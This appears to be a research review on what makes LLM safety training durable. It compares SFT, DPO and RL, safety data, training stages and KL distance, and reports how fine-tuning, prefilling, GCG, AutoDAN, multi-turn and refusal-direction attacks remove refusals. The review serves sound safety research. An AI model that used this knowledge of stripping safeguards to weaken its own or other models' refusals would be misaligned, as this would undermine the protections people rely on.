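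It is better to subtract each base model's score from that of its post-trained version, which the TamperBench pairs make possible. At eight billion parameters, the change was −0.03 for Qwen3 and +0.03 for Llama 3, so Qwen's post-training looks better by 0.06. But this figure compares the two post-training recipes only if each would have had the same effect on the other company's base model. The Granite result shows that this assumption can fail badly. The subtraction is also wrong if Qwen's base model had already learned to refuse during pretraining, because it would then attribute part of Qwen's safety training to the base model.

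## Undisclosed data and blended training stages

Two developers who start from the same base model will probably still use different safety data. They collect different harmful requests, word the refusals differently, and mix in different amounts of ordinary instruction data. Few developers publish these details. Most also train in several stages, so a released model rarely results from one method applied to known data.

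### How safety data could affect durability

The number of safety examples seems to matter, but the evidence conflicts on whether more examples make safety harder or easier to remove. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse, and trained it further for safety by SFT on either 256 examples or about 10,000. Both versions then had an ASR of 0%. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the ASR was 85.7% with 256 safety examples and 59.6% with 10,000. Both versions used the same loss function, so the 26-point gap must come from the data or from the longer training a larger dataset involves. On Qwen2.5-7B the gap was only 5 points.

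Ji and colleagues found the opposite when they tested their elasticity theory, perhaps because they attacked with unsafe examples instead of harmless ones.

Models given more safety examples may also keep more of their ability to refuse after an attack. Guo and colleagues made the attacked Llama models begin every answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". This lowered the ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. With that opening, the 10,000-example version could apparently still refuse nearly all harmful requests.

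The effect of the variety of safety examples is harder to separate from the effect of their number. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes versions of the chat model Tülu 2 7B trained with SFT on different amounts and mixtures of the WildJailbreak safety dataset. More examples made the model safer, and the full mixture worked better than parts of it against both plain and disguised harmful requests. A model that has seen a wider range of harmful requests might also keep more of its refusals under attack, but the experiment measured safety only before any attempt to remove it.

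The wording of refusals also affects durability, as Zhang and colleagues' experiments on hard and natural refusals showed. Adding reasoning to the response is a bigger change. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three models to compare ordinary SFT, SFT on reasoning that justifies each safety decision, and the preference method ORPO. They conclude that the training method, not just the data, changes how a model computes a refusal internally. But their most consistent finding was that training on reasoning produced a distinct kind of computation in all three models. This training appears to differ from ordinary SFT in the content of the responses rather than the loss, so the finding at least partly reflects a difference in data.

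Some datasets also contain recovery examples, in which the response begins with the first words of a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal. Ordinary safety examples go straight from the harmful request to a refusal. Recovery examples train a model to refuse even after it has started a harmful answer, so it may still refuse when an attack changes only the opening words of its response.

The share of ordinary data could also matter because a model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse all kinds of requests more often. Later fine-tuning on a few harmless examples might then undo this tendency along with the useful refusals. If the safety data also include harmless requests with helpful answers, the model has to learn to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. This mechanism is plausible but not established.

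Many safety datasets also contain responses written by an already aligned model. For example, GPT-4o wrote the refusals in Guo and colleagues' larger dataset. A model trained to imitate them picks up some of GPT-4o's style and tendencies in what to refuse, whatever methods OpenAI used to produce these traits. An "SFT model" can therefore inherit the results of another company's reinforcement learning. The source of the responses may also affect how well the data suit the model being trained, as Jia and colleagues suggested for STAR-1.

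### Studies that change the data along with the method

Research papers often have these problems too, even though the researchers control the training. This is usually because the researchers are trying to answer a different question.

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with both SFT and DPO. SFT used refusals from the LLM-LAT dataset, while DPO used pairs of safe and harmful responses from PKU-SafeRLHF. The table gives their results for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

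| Model | ASR after SFT | ASR after DPO | Harmless requests refused after SFT | Harmless requests refused after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 17.0% | 17.0% | 18.8% | 2.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.6% | 0.0% | 28.4% | 34.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.6% | 16.4% | 7.6% | 4.8% |

On Llama, the two methods gave the same ASR, but the SFT model refused far more harmless requests. The difference could be an advantage of DPO, or it could equally result from training the SFT model on refusals alone. On Mistral, SFT looks much safer than DPO. The gap of nearly 16 points is unlikely to be due to chance, since the ASR of another variant in the paper had a standard deviation of 2.4 to 5.5 points across four repeated runs. But the gap could come from either the method or the dataset.

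Yu and colleagues were mainly comparing ways of restricting which weights change within each method, so the different datasets are not a problem for their comparison. They also measured only initial safety for the aligned models. If someone attacked these models to compare SFT with DPO, the difference in data would confound the result.

*QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with GRPO, a form of online RL. Both methods used the same 1,600 harmful prompts and started from Llama-3.1-8B-Uncensored, a version of Meta's chat model that a third party had fine-tuned to answer harmful requests. They differed in what the model learned from. In each DPO pair, the better response came from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the worse one from the uncensored model, so DPO taught the model to imitate one that had already been through Meta's alignment training.

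In the RL runs, the model wrote a draft, a critique and a revision. A judge model then scored the draft and the revision against 167 questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Other language models had largely written these questions. Before RL, the model went through SFT on 500 additional prompts to learn this format.

| Training | Average ASR, six safety benchmarks | Average ASR, HarmBench attacks |
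|---|---|---|
| SFT on 500 examples, then RL for 100 steps | 18.7% | 51.8% |
| DPO for 100 steps | 34.9% | 67.3% |
| DPO for 800 steps | 18.4% | 43.0% |

At 100 steps, the RL model was clearly safer. That doesn't show that RL is the better objective, because the RL model also had extra SFT, different supervision and a chance to revise its answer. The evaluation scored only the revised answer, although the draft often contained harmful material. At 800 steps, DPO matched the RL model on the ordinary benchmarks and beat it on HarmBench.

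The starting model also complicates the comparison. After Guo and colleagues attacked a model with 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the ASR back to 0%. If the uncensored Llama in *QA-LIGN* had kept as much of Meta's training as their model did, both methods may have been reviving old refusals instead of creating new ones. A method that is good at reviving refusals could still be poor at creating them.

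Latif and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared GRPO with an evolutionary method, which tests many random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score well. Their evolutionary runs used 30 prompts, half of them harmful, while the GRPO run used 1,000, 80% of them harmful. They acknowledge that this comparison can't isolate the optimiser's effect.

Guo and colleagues made the comparison closest to a test of durability. They also trained a DPO version of Llama 3.1 and attacked it with the same harmless data. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) at each point.

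| Extra safety training | Before the attack | After 100 harmless examples | After 5,000 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| SFT on 256 examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| SFT on about 10,000 examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| DPO | 0% | 67.0% | 67.9% |

After 100 harmless examples, DPO looks much more durable than SFT on 256 examples and somewhat less durable than SFT on 10,000. A researcher could therefore conclude that DPO is more durable than SFT or less durable, depending on which SFT model they compare it with.

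The DPO version differs from the others in more than its objective. Guo and colleagues trained it for two passes over the data with a learning rate of 0.000001, and the SFT versions for five passes at a rate 20 times higher. The batch sizes also differed. The DPO data were pairs of responses instead of single refusals, and the paper doesn't give the number or source of the pairs. The paper refers to the DPO run's starting point as "the base model", which probably means Meta's finished chat model. If so, every model in the table had already been through Meta's own safety training.

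The 7-point gap between DPO and SFT on 10,000 examples may also be partly noise. Elsewhere in the paper, the same SFT model reached 63.4% after fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples, which would halve the gap. After 5,000 examples there is no gap.

The DPO result shows that DPO doesn't make a model's safety immune to removal. Guo and colleagues also take it as a sign that fragility doesn't depend on the alignment algorithm, but with one DPO model and different data, the result can't show that the two methods are equally fragile.

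### Separating the data from the loss

A better approach is to train with each loss on each kind of data. For example, in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-It with SFT, DPO and other losses, with and without recovery examples. The methods shared the same learning rate, batch size, number of passes over the data, and pool of 400 harmful and 400 ordinary prompts.

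To make a recovery example, the researchers took a harmful prompt, added the first few words of a harmful answer, and kept the refusal as the correct continuation. They varied the number of words at random so the model would learn to stop at different points. They then tested the models with prefilling, an attack in which someone writes the start of a harmful answer and lets the model continue.

Recovery examples made the models more resistant to prefilling with both SFT and DPO, but the gain was smaller with DPO. If one developer used SFT with recovery examples and another used DPO without them, comparing their two models alone would not show how much of the difference came from the examples and how much from the loss.

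Zhao and colleagues explain DPO's smaller gain by the way its updates shrink during training. Let r_s be the probability of the refusal under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model, and let r_h be the same ratio for the harmful answer. In their simplified derivation, DPO multiplies each update by

w = r_h^β / (r_s^β + r_h^β)

where β is a setting, 0.5 in these experiments. At the start, both ratios are 1 and w is 0.5. Suppose training makes the harmful answer 10,000 times less probable and leaves the refusal unchanged. Then w falls to about 0.01, and DPO nearly stops updating on this example even though the refusal is no more probable than before. A factor of 10,000 is not extreme for a whole response. In an answer of 100 tokens, it only requires each token to become about 9% less probable. SFT has no such weight, so it keeps raising the probability of the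 refusal regardless of what happens to the harmful answer.

The next table compares DPO to SFT that included recovery examples, under four attacks. GCG and AutoDAN search automatically for prompts that make a model comply, and the multi-turn attack works up to a harmful request over several messages. Zhao and colleagues don't state whether the DPO model in this comparison was also trained on recovery examples.

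| Attack | Llama, SFT | Llama, DPO | Gemma, SFT | Gemma, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 7.1% | 21.0% | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| GCG | 14.3% | 13.3% | 15.6% | 14.8% |
| AutoDAN | 13.6% | 13.8% | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Multi-turn | 51.1% | 52.1% | 50.5% | 44.6% |

Zhao and colleagues write that the ranking of methods stays consistent across attacks, but the numbers for SFT and DPO don't really support this. SFT has a clear advantage against prefilling, which closely resembles the recovery examples. The two methods are nearly level in most other comparisons, and DPO does better on Gemma under the multi-turn attack. A method may therefore look more robust partly because its training data resembled the test.

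All of these attacks change the model's input. Researchers would have to fine-tune the same models on harmful or harmless data to find out whether recovery examples also protect against changes to the weights, and whether they again help SFT more.

### What developers disclose about their stages

Nobody outside the company can run such an experiment on released models, and public descriptions of their training vary a lot in detail. Meta's technical report on Llama 3 describes several rounds of post-training, each with SFT followed by DPO, with safety data in both stages. There was no online RL stage, although people often loosely describe Llama chat models as products of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

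The Qwen3 developers say they trained their largest models in two rounds of supervised training alternating with two rounds of RL. The smaller models mostly skipped this sequence and learned from the outputs of larger ones. All four Qwen3 sizes that Hossain and colleagues attacked in TamperBench are among these smaller models, so even a complete account of the larger models' RL would not explain how the attacked models learned to refuse.

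OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models with SFT and then large-scale RL, after filtering some dangerous material out of the pretraining data. It released only the final models.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes much more about how it trains its models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the recipe that Ai2 first used for its Tülu 3 models and then applied to OLMo 2. The recipe is SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the model's answer is correct. The SFT data for the 7B and 13B models contain 939,104 prompts. In *Olmo 3*, its November 2025 announcement of a newer family, Ai2 promises access to the whole development process, including the training data.

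| Family | Main stages after pretraining | Where safety data enter | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Repeated rounds of SFT and DPO | SFT and DPO | Base and final models, but not the data |
| Qwen3, small models | Learning from larger Qwen3 models | Not specified | Base and final models, but not the data |
| gpt-oss | SFT, then RL | Post-training, plus a pretraining filter | Final models only |
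| Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | At least SFT | Data and a checkpoint from each stage |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | SFT, DPO, RL | At least SFT and DPO | Data and a checkpoint from each stage |

The label "safety data in SFT and DPO" can omit large differences between the two stages, as the published Olmo 3 data show. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces part of the breakdown, which lists 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 DPO pairs. One of the safety datasets, CoCoNot, contributes 10,957 examples to SFT and 2,203 pairs to DPO. SFT therefore has about five times as many CoCoNot examples, but they make up 0.5% of its data, compared with 1.5% for DPO. It isn't obvious whether the number or the share matters more for how durable the safety training is. Outsiders don't know either figure for Llama 3 or Qwen3.

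Data can also differ within one open model family. Ai2 used one SFT mixture for OLMo 2 7B and 13B and a slightly modified one for the 1B and 32B models. For DPO, it collected responses from development versions of the 7B and 13B models and built a separate dataset for each size. Small and large OLMo 2 models being compared therefore differ in post-training data as well as size, though in this case a reader can look up the differences.

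### Why the last stage can't take all the credit

An "RL-trained" model has usually had SFT first, often with preference training in between. Online RL can only reward responses the model already sometimes produces, and a base model may rarely give a well-formed answer or a clear refusal. SFT makes such responses common enough for RL to reinforce. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a blog post by one of the Olmo developers, reports large gains from every post-training stage of the reasoning models and says that neither SFT nor RL was enough alone.

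The order also determines how much each stage can teach about refusing. In GRPO, the model writes a group of responses to one prompt, and training compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every response in the group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

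Suppose the reward is 1 for refusing a harmful request and 0 for complying, and each group has five responses. If the model refuses half the time, all five responses will get the same reward in only about 6% of groups. If SFT has already raised the refusal rate to 97%, this will happen in about 86% of groups. The model then has far fewer chances to learn refusal from RL, although a more detailed reward could still distinguish good refusals from bad ones.

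DPO can run into the same difficulty when it uses the model's own responses. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, built DPO pairs from the outputs of a model that had already been through safety SFT. Most harmful prompts produced no pair because the model never complied, which left no harmful response to use as the rejected one. The researchers chose not to use harmful responses from another model. Dineen and colleagues did, so they had a pair for every prompt. Two DPO runs can therefore contain very different amounts of safety training, depending on what training came before and where the pairs came from.

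The first stage to include safety data will often produce most of the gain in safety. If SFT raises the refusal rate from 20% to 97% and RL then raises it to 98%, RL has added one percentage point. If RL had come first, it might have produced most of the increase. A stage's contribution therefore depends on when it occurs in training as well as on its method.

Later training stages can also partly undo the effects of earlier ones. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, models refused less often after DPO than before it. Latif and colleagues found something similar in the two main branches of Olmo 3 7B. The Instruct branch answers directly, and the Think branch reasons at length first. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that led to an unsafe final answer.

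| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after SFT, DPO and RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after SFT, DPO and RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT accounts for nearly all the improvement over the base model. DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both branches, and RL brought it back down on SORRY-Bench. The final Instruct model would usually be called an "RL model", but it was safer before DPO and RL than after them. The difference on SORRY-Bench is about four responses out of 436, so it means little, but on AILuminate it is about 60 responses across 1,200 prompts.

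*How I Aligned Your Model* reports the same broad pattern across several model families. The base models hardly ever refused harmful requests, while the instruction-tuned versions refused reliably. But "instruction-tuned" seems to cover all training between the base model and the released chat model, so this finding doesn't separate the effects of SFT, DPO and RL.

Testing a model between training stages can narrow down what made it safer. Dineen and colleagues tested their model after SFT on 500 examples and before RL. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 91% to 81% with SFT and then to 34% with RL. On another set, ALERT, SFT raised it from 41% to 61% before RL lowered it to 15%. Most of the safety gain came during RL, but the paper includes no run with RL alone, so it is unclear whether RL would have worked without SFT.

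A training stage can change how easily an attack removes a model's refusals without changing the refusal rate, for example by spreading the behaviour over more of the network or by concentrating it. A stage could also make a model safer without making the new refusals last. The only way to find out how a stage affects durability is to attack the model before and after it.

### What stage checkpoints can isolate

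Checkpoints from each training stage let researchers isolate the effect of one stage. OLMo 2's DPO checkpoint was trained directly from its SFT checkpoint, so the two share an architecture, pretraining and SFT data. If an attack affects them differently, the cause must be something in the DPO stage, apart from random variation and differences in how the researchers ran the test. This comparison supports a much stronger conclusion than one between models from two companies.

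However, the DPO stage combines an objective, a dataset, a learning rate and a number of steps. The checkpoints can show their combined effect, but not which of them was responsible or what would have happened if Ai2 had spent the same additional training on more SFT. They also show the effect of RL only when it is added to SFT and DPO, not when it is used in place of them.

A released checkpoint also reflects the developer's choices about when to stop a stage or which settings to keep. When *2 OLMo 2 Furious* compares learning rates for DPO, it plots an average score that leaves out safety. This is reasonable for a general-purpose model, but it suggests that the released DPO checkpoint may not be the best one for preserving refusals. Any weakness from that choice would count against DPO in a comparison of methods.

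Olmo 3 also includes a branch called RL-Zero, in which Ai2 applied RL directly to the base model. This branch appears to provide the missing comparison between RL without SFT and SFT without RL. Latif and colleagues tested five RL-Zero versions, which differ in what the RL rewarded. On SORRY-Bench, the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of prompts. The rate was 10.3% for the version trained on instruction following, 20.2% for a mixture of tasks, 25.7% for code, 35.1% for maths and 55.7% for general chat.

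All five versions share a base model and the label "RL", but they range from much safer than the base model to considerably less safe. The choice of which version represents RL would therefore largely decide the result of a comparison with SFT. The low figure for the instruction-following version doesn't prove that it learned to refuse, because unhelpful responses also count as safe. These figures again measure only initial safety, not how long the safety of any version would last.

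Few studies have tested safety removal across successive public checkpoints. The main example is Labunets's OLMo 2 experiment, in which the attack on internal states worked less well after SFT than after the later stages. The direction Labunets calculated had no useful effect on the base model, so the weakness to this attack had appeared by the SFT stage and grew afterwards.

DPO seems to have made refusals depend more on the existing refusal direction, rather than creating a new one that was easier to attack. The direction at the SFT checkpoint pointed almost the same way as the one in the final model, and its length was similar at most layers. The increased dependence might come from the DPO objective, the preference data, or simply further training. The later checkpoints were about equally vulnerable, so there is little sign that RLVR itself made much difference to this attack.

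The contrast is between the SFT checkpoint and all later checkpoints, the first of which came from DPO. It would be wrong to say that "RL makes refusals fragile", because the change was already present before RL, the last stage, began.

Other studies attack some of the same models without following them from stage to stage. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) describes a harmful fine-tuning attack that uses 5 to 100 examples, with three runs at each dataset size. Its six targets include OLMo 2 Instruct at two sizes, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Tülu 3 8B at the DPO stage. The last two come from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model, so comparing them would avoid differences in pretraining. But both went through SFT and DPO, and any gap would reflect the two developers' whole post-training recipes.

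Running the same attack on the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of Tülu 3 or Olmo 3 would be inexpensive and would show whether Labunets' pattern extends to changes in the weights. Newer releases don't always allow this comparison. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, presents five small models with intermediate checkpoints, but all are base models, so anyone comparing alignment stages on them will have to do the alignment training first.

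## Amount of training and distance from the starting model

Each OLMo 2 checkpoint has also had more training than the one before it. If one model's refusals outlast another's, the reason may be that its developer trained it for longer, or with settings that changed it more. The other method might have done as well with the same training length and settings.

### Steps, examples, compute and distance

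"Amount of training" can mean the number of updates to the weights (steps), the number of prompts or responses the model learns from (examples), or the total arithmetic that training requires (compute). Distance is how far the model's behaviour ends up from that of the reference model, usually measured by KL divergence. Researchers can match two methods on one of these four measures, but the methods will usually still differ on the others.

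The methods use different amounts of compute per prompt. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it. If all responses have the same length, and running the model on one response takes 1 unit of compute, then training on it takes about 3. SFT trains on one response per prompt, which takes 3 units. DPO trains on two responses and also runs the reference model on both, which takes 8. An online RL method such as GRPO, sampling five responses per prompt, generates all five, runs the reference model on them and trains on them, which takes 25. A hundred steps of GRPO would therefore take about eight times as much compute as a hundred steps of SFT with the same number of prompts per step.

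Training with more compute doesn't necessarily move a model further from its starting point. In one experiment, *Retaining by Doing* trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for two epochs on the same instruction-following prompts with either SFT or GRPO. The KL divergence from the starting model was 61.1 after SFT and 2.6 after GRPO, although GRPO needs far more compute per prompt. The distance also depends on the task. When the same model trained with GRPO on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the divergence was 70.6.

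The amount of training can determine which method looks better. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) trained the small base model Qwen3-0.6B-Base on maths problems with mild SFT, deliberately heavy SFT, and light online RL. The last column shows how much of its original score the model kept on two unrelated tests.

| Training | Maths accuracy | Score kept on other tests |
|---|---|---|
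| None | 0.448 | |
| Mild SFT | 0.512 | 100% |
| Heavy SFT | 0.420 | 83% |
| Online RL | 0.472 | 99% |

RL learned more and forgot less than heavy SFT, but it learned less than mild SFT and forgot about as much. A comparison of safety training methods could also depend on how heavy the SFT is, though these results come from one small model and the tests don't measure refusals.

### The KL penalty

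Online RL usually has an explicit control on distance. Let π be the model in training, π_ref the reference model, and r(x, y) the reward for response y to prompt x. Training tries to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π‖π_ref)

where the average E is over the model's own responses and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training could reach the exact maximum, the resulting model would be

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

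where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. To see why this is the maximum, solve the formula for r and substitute it into the objective, which becomes β · log Z(x) − β · D(π‖π*). Training can't change the first term, and the second is largest when π equals π*.

Only the ratio r/β appears in the solution, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Two developers who both report β = 0.1 may therefore have moved their models very different distances from the starting model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that the best β changed with the reward model. Overall performance dropped sharply as β shrank with a smaller reward model, but held up much better at low values with a larger one.

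If the model can only refuse or comply, the solution becomes simpler still. The log-odds of refusal are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of refusing, and

log-odds after training = log-odds before + (reward for refusing − reward for complying)/β

Suppose the reference model refuses a harmful request 20% of the time, which is a log-odds of −1.39, and refusing earns 1 more unit of reward than complying. With β = 0.2, training adds 5 to the log-odds, and the model refuses 97.4% of the time. With β = 0.1, it adds 10, and the model refuses 99.98% of the time.

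These two versions would be hard to tell apart before an attack. On 60 harmful requests, the number Labunets used, the first would comply once or twice and the second almost certainly never. If later fine-tuning lowers the log-odds of refusal by 5 in both, the first version's refusal rate falls back to 20%, while the second's is still 97.4%. The second version looks far more durable, even though the method, the reference model and the reward are all the same. If the two versions came from companies that used different methods, a reader could easily credit the second company's method for the difference.

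The example assumes that the attack lowers both models' log-odds by the same amount. The next table compares this assumption with two others, with the attack's strength set in each case so that the β = 0.2 version ends at 20%.

| What the attack does | Refusals left, β = 0.2 | Refusals left, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the log-odds of refusal by 5 | 20% | 97.4% |
| Moves each model the same KL distance | 20% | 64% |
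| Undoes everything that safety training added | 20% | 20% |

This two-outcome model gives some reason to expect the first row of the table, because each small step of SFT on harmful answers lowers the log-odds of refusing in proportion to the current probability of refusing, which starts at nearly 1 in both versions. But a real network uses the same weights for many behaviours, and strongly trained refusals may be less stable for other reasons. Ji and colleagues found that more strongly aligned models could revert faster. If that happened here, the β = 0.1 version would do worse than in any row of the table.

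Even the KL divergence can fail to show the difference between the two versions. Measured from the trained model to the reference, as in the penalty, it is 1.45 for β = 0.2 and 1.61 for β = 0.1. In this example it cannot exceed 1.61, however strongly the model prefers to refuse. Measured in the other direction, it is 2.42 and 6.39. Researchers who report that two models moved about equally far should therefore also report which direction they measured.

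β has a different role in DPO, where it affects how soon the updates fade. In the formula from Zhao and colleagues, with β = 0.5, DPO nearly stops updating on a pair once the refusal has gained a factor of 10,000 on the harmful answer. With β = 0.1, the same slowdown takes a factor of 10²⁰. A low β thus lets DPO keep widening the gap for much longer, but how far it gets also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), lowering β from 0.20 to 0.05 raised the first-token margin, a measure of how strongly a model favours its opening token, from 3.79 to 4.07. Those tests used factual questions, so the effect on refusals could be different.

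SFT normally has no β, and its distance from the starting model depends on the data, the learning rate and when the developer stops training. The stopping point also matters in RL because real runs rarely reach the optimum in the formula. In the RL runs in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence.

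### More safety training with the same method

In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) come close to testing the toy example on a real model. They used DPO to train versions of the base model Llama-2-7B for safety, varying only the number of preference pairs. Every version used β = 0.1 and three passes over the data. They then fine-tuned each version on GSM8K, a set of harmless maths problems, and tested it on 100 harmful requests.

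| Preference pairs | ASR before maths fine-tuning | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| 22,500 | 0% | 53% |
| 32,800 | 0% | 32% |
| 45,000 | 1% | 36% |
| 65,600 | 0% | 15% |

All four versions looked almost perfectly safe at first. After the maths training, the one with the least safety training was more than three times as harmful as the one with the most. Because the number of passes was fixed, training on the larger dataset also took more steps, about 1,540 compared with 530, so the experiment doesn't show whether the additional data or the additional steps helped.

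The exact figures are uncertain because the paper reports them inconsistently. Elsewhere it gives ASRs of 47% and 11% for the smallest and largest datasets, and the main text gives 33% for the smallest. More safety data also didn't always lower the ASR. In a wider test with two models and three kinds of fine-tuning, it did so in four of the six cases. One exception was an attack on Llama that used ten examples to teach the model to be "absolutely obedient", where the average ASR was 69% with the smaller dataset and 84% with the larger one. The other was maths fine-tuning of Mistral-7B, where the ASR was 12% with the smaller dataset and 22% with the larger one.

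Perin and colleagues also moved models further without any more training. They took the difference between the aligned and unaligned weights and looked for the fewest main directions of that difference that could make the unaligned model about as safe as the aligned one. They then multiplied the part of the difference along those directions by 1.25 and added it to the aligned weights. Six directions per weight matrix were enough for the model trained on 65,600 pairs. The change lowered its ASR from 52% to 7% after harmless fine-tuning on the Dolly instruction dataset, and from 63% to 9% after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. Because the original alignment method and data were the same, this is good evidence that how far safety training has moved a model can affect durability.

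The direction of the movement mattered too. Exaggerating the whole difference in weights worked less well than exaggerating its main directions and made the model produce nonsense sooner. Perin and colleagues measured changes in the weights, but the same caution applies to KL divergence. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the KL penalty limits how far a model moves but penalises helpful and harmful changes alike. Two models can be equally far from the reference model but differ greatly in how much of that distance comes from learning to refuse.

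### Where in the response the model moves

A single figure for distance also does not show where in a response the change occurs. The divergence for a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token, each averaged over the text before that token. A total of 3 could come from one large change at the first token or from a change of 0.03 at each of a hundred tokens.

In 2024, Qi and colleagues used Llama-2 and Gemma models to test their claim that safety training mostly affects the opening of a response. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards no longer worked. At each position in those answers, they compared the aligned model's next-token probabilities with its base model's. The probabilities diverged much more at the first few tokens than later on.

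A base model needs little more than the right opening words in its response to appear safe. Qi and colleagues made base models start their responses with a fixed phrase and measured how often the complete response was harmful.

| Opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

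A training method can therefore reach a high refusal rate by changing only the opening of the response, which also makes the refusals easy to remove. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, the first tokens had the highest loss and produced the largest updates, and their probabilities changed most. If two methods moved a model equally far in total, the one that changed the whole response might well be safer than the one that changed only the opening when an attacker supplies a harmful opening. Current models may be less shallow than Llama-2, since developers can now train on recovery examples, but total KL divergence still wouldn't show whether they are.

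### Does online RL forget less because it moves less?

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal) makes the best-known claim about distance, that online RL forgets less than SFT because it finds solutions closer to the starting model. Suppose, for example, that a model complies with a harmful request 80% of the time, refuses in its usual words 15% of the time, and refuses with a formal apology 5% of the time. RL that rewards any refusal will scale up both kinds, to 75% and 25%, for a divergence of 1.61 from the starting model. SFT on examples that all use the formal apology will push that response towards 100%, for a divergence of 3.00. Both models now always refuse, but the SFT model has moved nearly twice as far because its training also changed the wording of its refusals.

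The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, using SFT and RL without a KL penalty, with dozens of settings for each. They compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on older ones, which is much fairer than comparing one run of each. RL left the older abilities almost unchanged, while models trained with SFT lost more of them as they improved on the new task.

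To find out why, they built a simpler task in which a small network labels images of handwritten digits. Any even digit is a correct label for an even image, and any odd digit for an odd one, so there are many correct solutions at different distances from the starting network. The divergence from the starting network, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, meaning that a curve based on it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Changes in the weights were much weaker predictors, with R² values between 0.34 and 0.58.

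The most convincing test used SFT on the set of correct labels closest to the network's original outputs. Training on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. So in this task, RL's advantage came from the solution it found, and SFT could get the same advantage with the right data.

The evidence is weaker for language models, where R² was 0.71. Lambert's textbook summary of the result gives only the figure of 0.96 from the digit task.

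*Retaining by Doing* also finds that RL forgets less than SFT, but it finds a weaker link between forgetting and distance from the starting model. Its experiments covered four models, three tasks, and two kinds of SFT, one using responses from a larger model and the other using correct responses the model itself wrote before training. The paper lists KL divergences for the two smallest models, and the table shows results for one of them, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In each cell, the first number is the KL divergence and the second is the average drop on other tests, in percentage points.

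| Task | SFT, larger model's responses | SFT, own responses | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 61.1; 26.2 | 52.4; 6.9 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| General knowledge | 48.4; 28.9 | 39.3; 34.6 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Arithmetic puzzle | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 796.7; 25.3 | 70.6; −0.6 |

Within each task, GRPO always moved least from the starting model and forgot least, as *RL's Razor* predicts. But of the two kinds of SFT, the one that moved less forgot more general knowledge. Distances also can't be compared across tasks, since GRPO moved further on the arithmetic puzzle than SFT did on instruction following, yet forgot nothing. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between distance and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would explain only about a quarter of the variation.

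Learning from the model's own current responses helped protect older abilities, but the KL penalty doesn't seem to have. GRPO did about as well without the penalty as with it, except when Llama models trained on instruction following. SFT came close to RL when the model wrote new training responses at the start of each pass. A difference between SFT and RL may therefore come from how fresh the training data is rather than from the training method.

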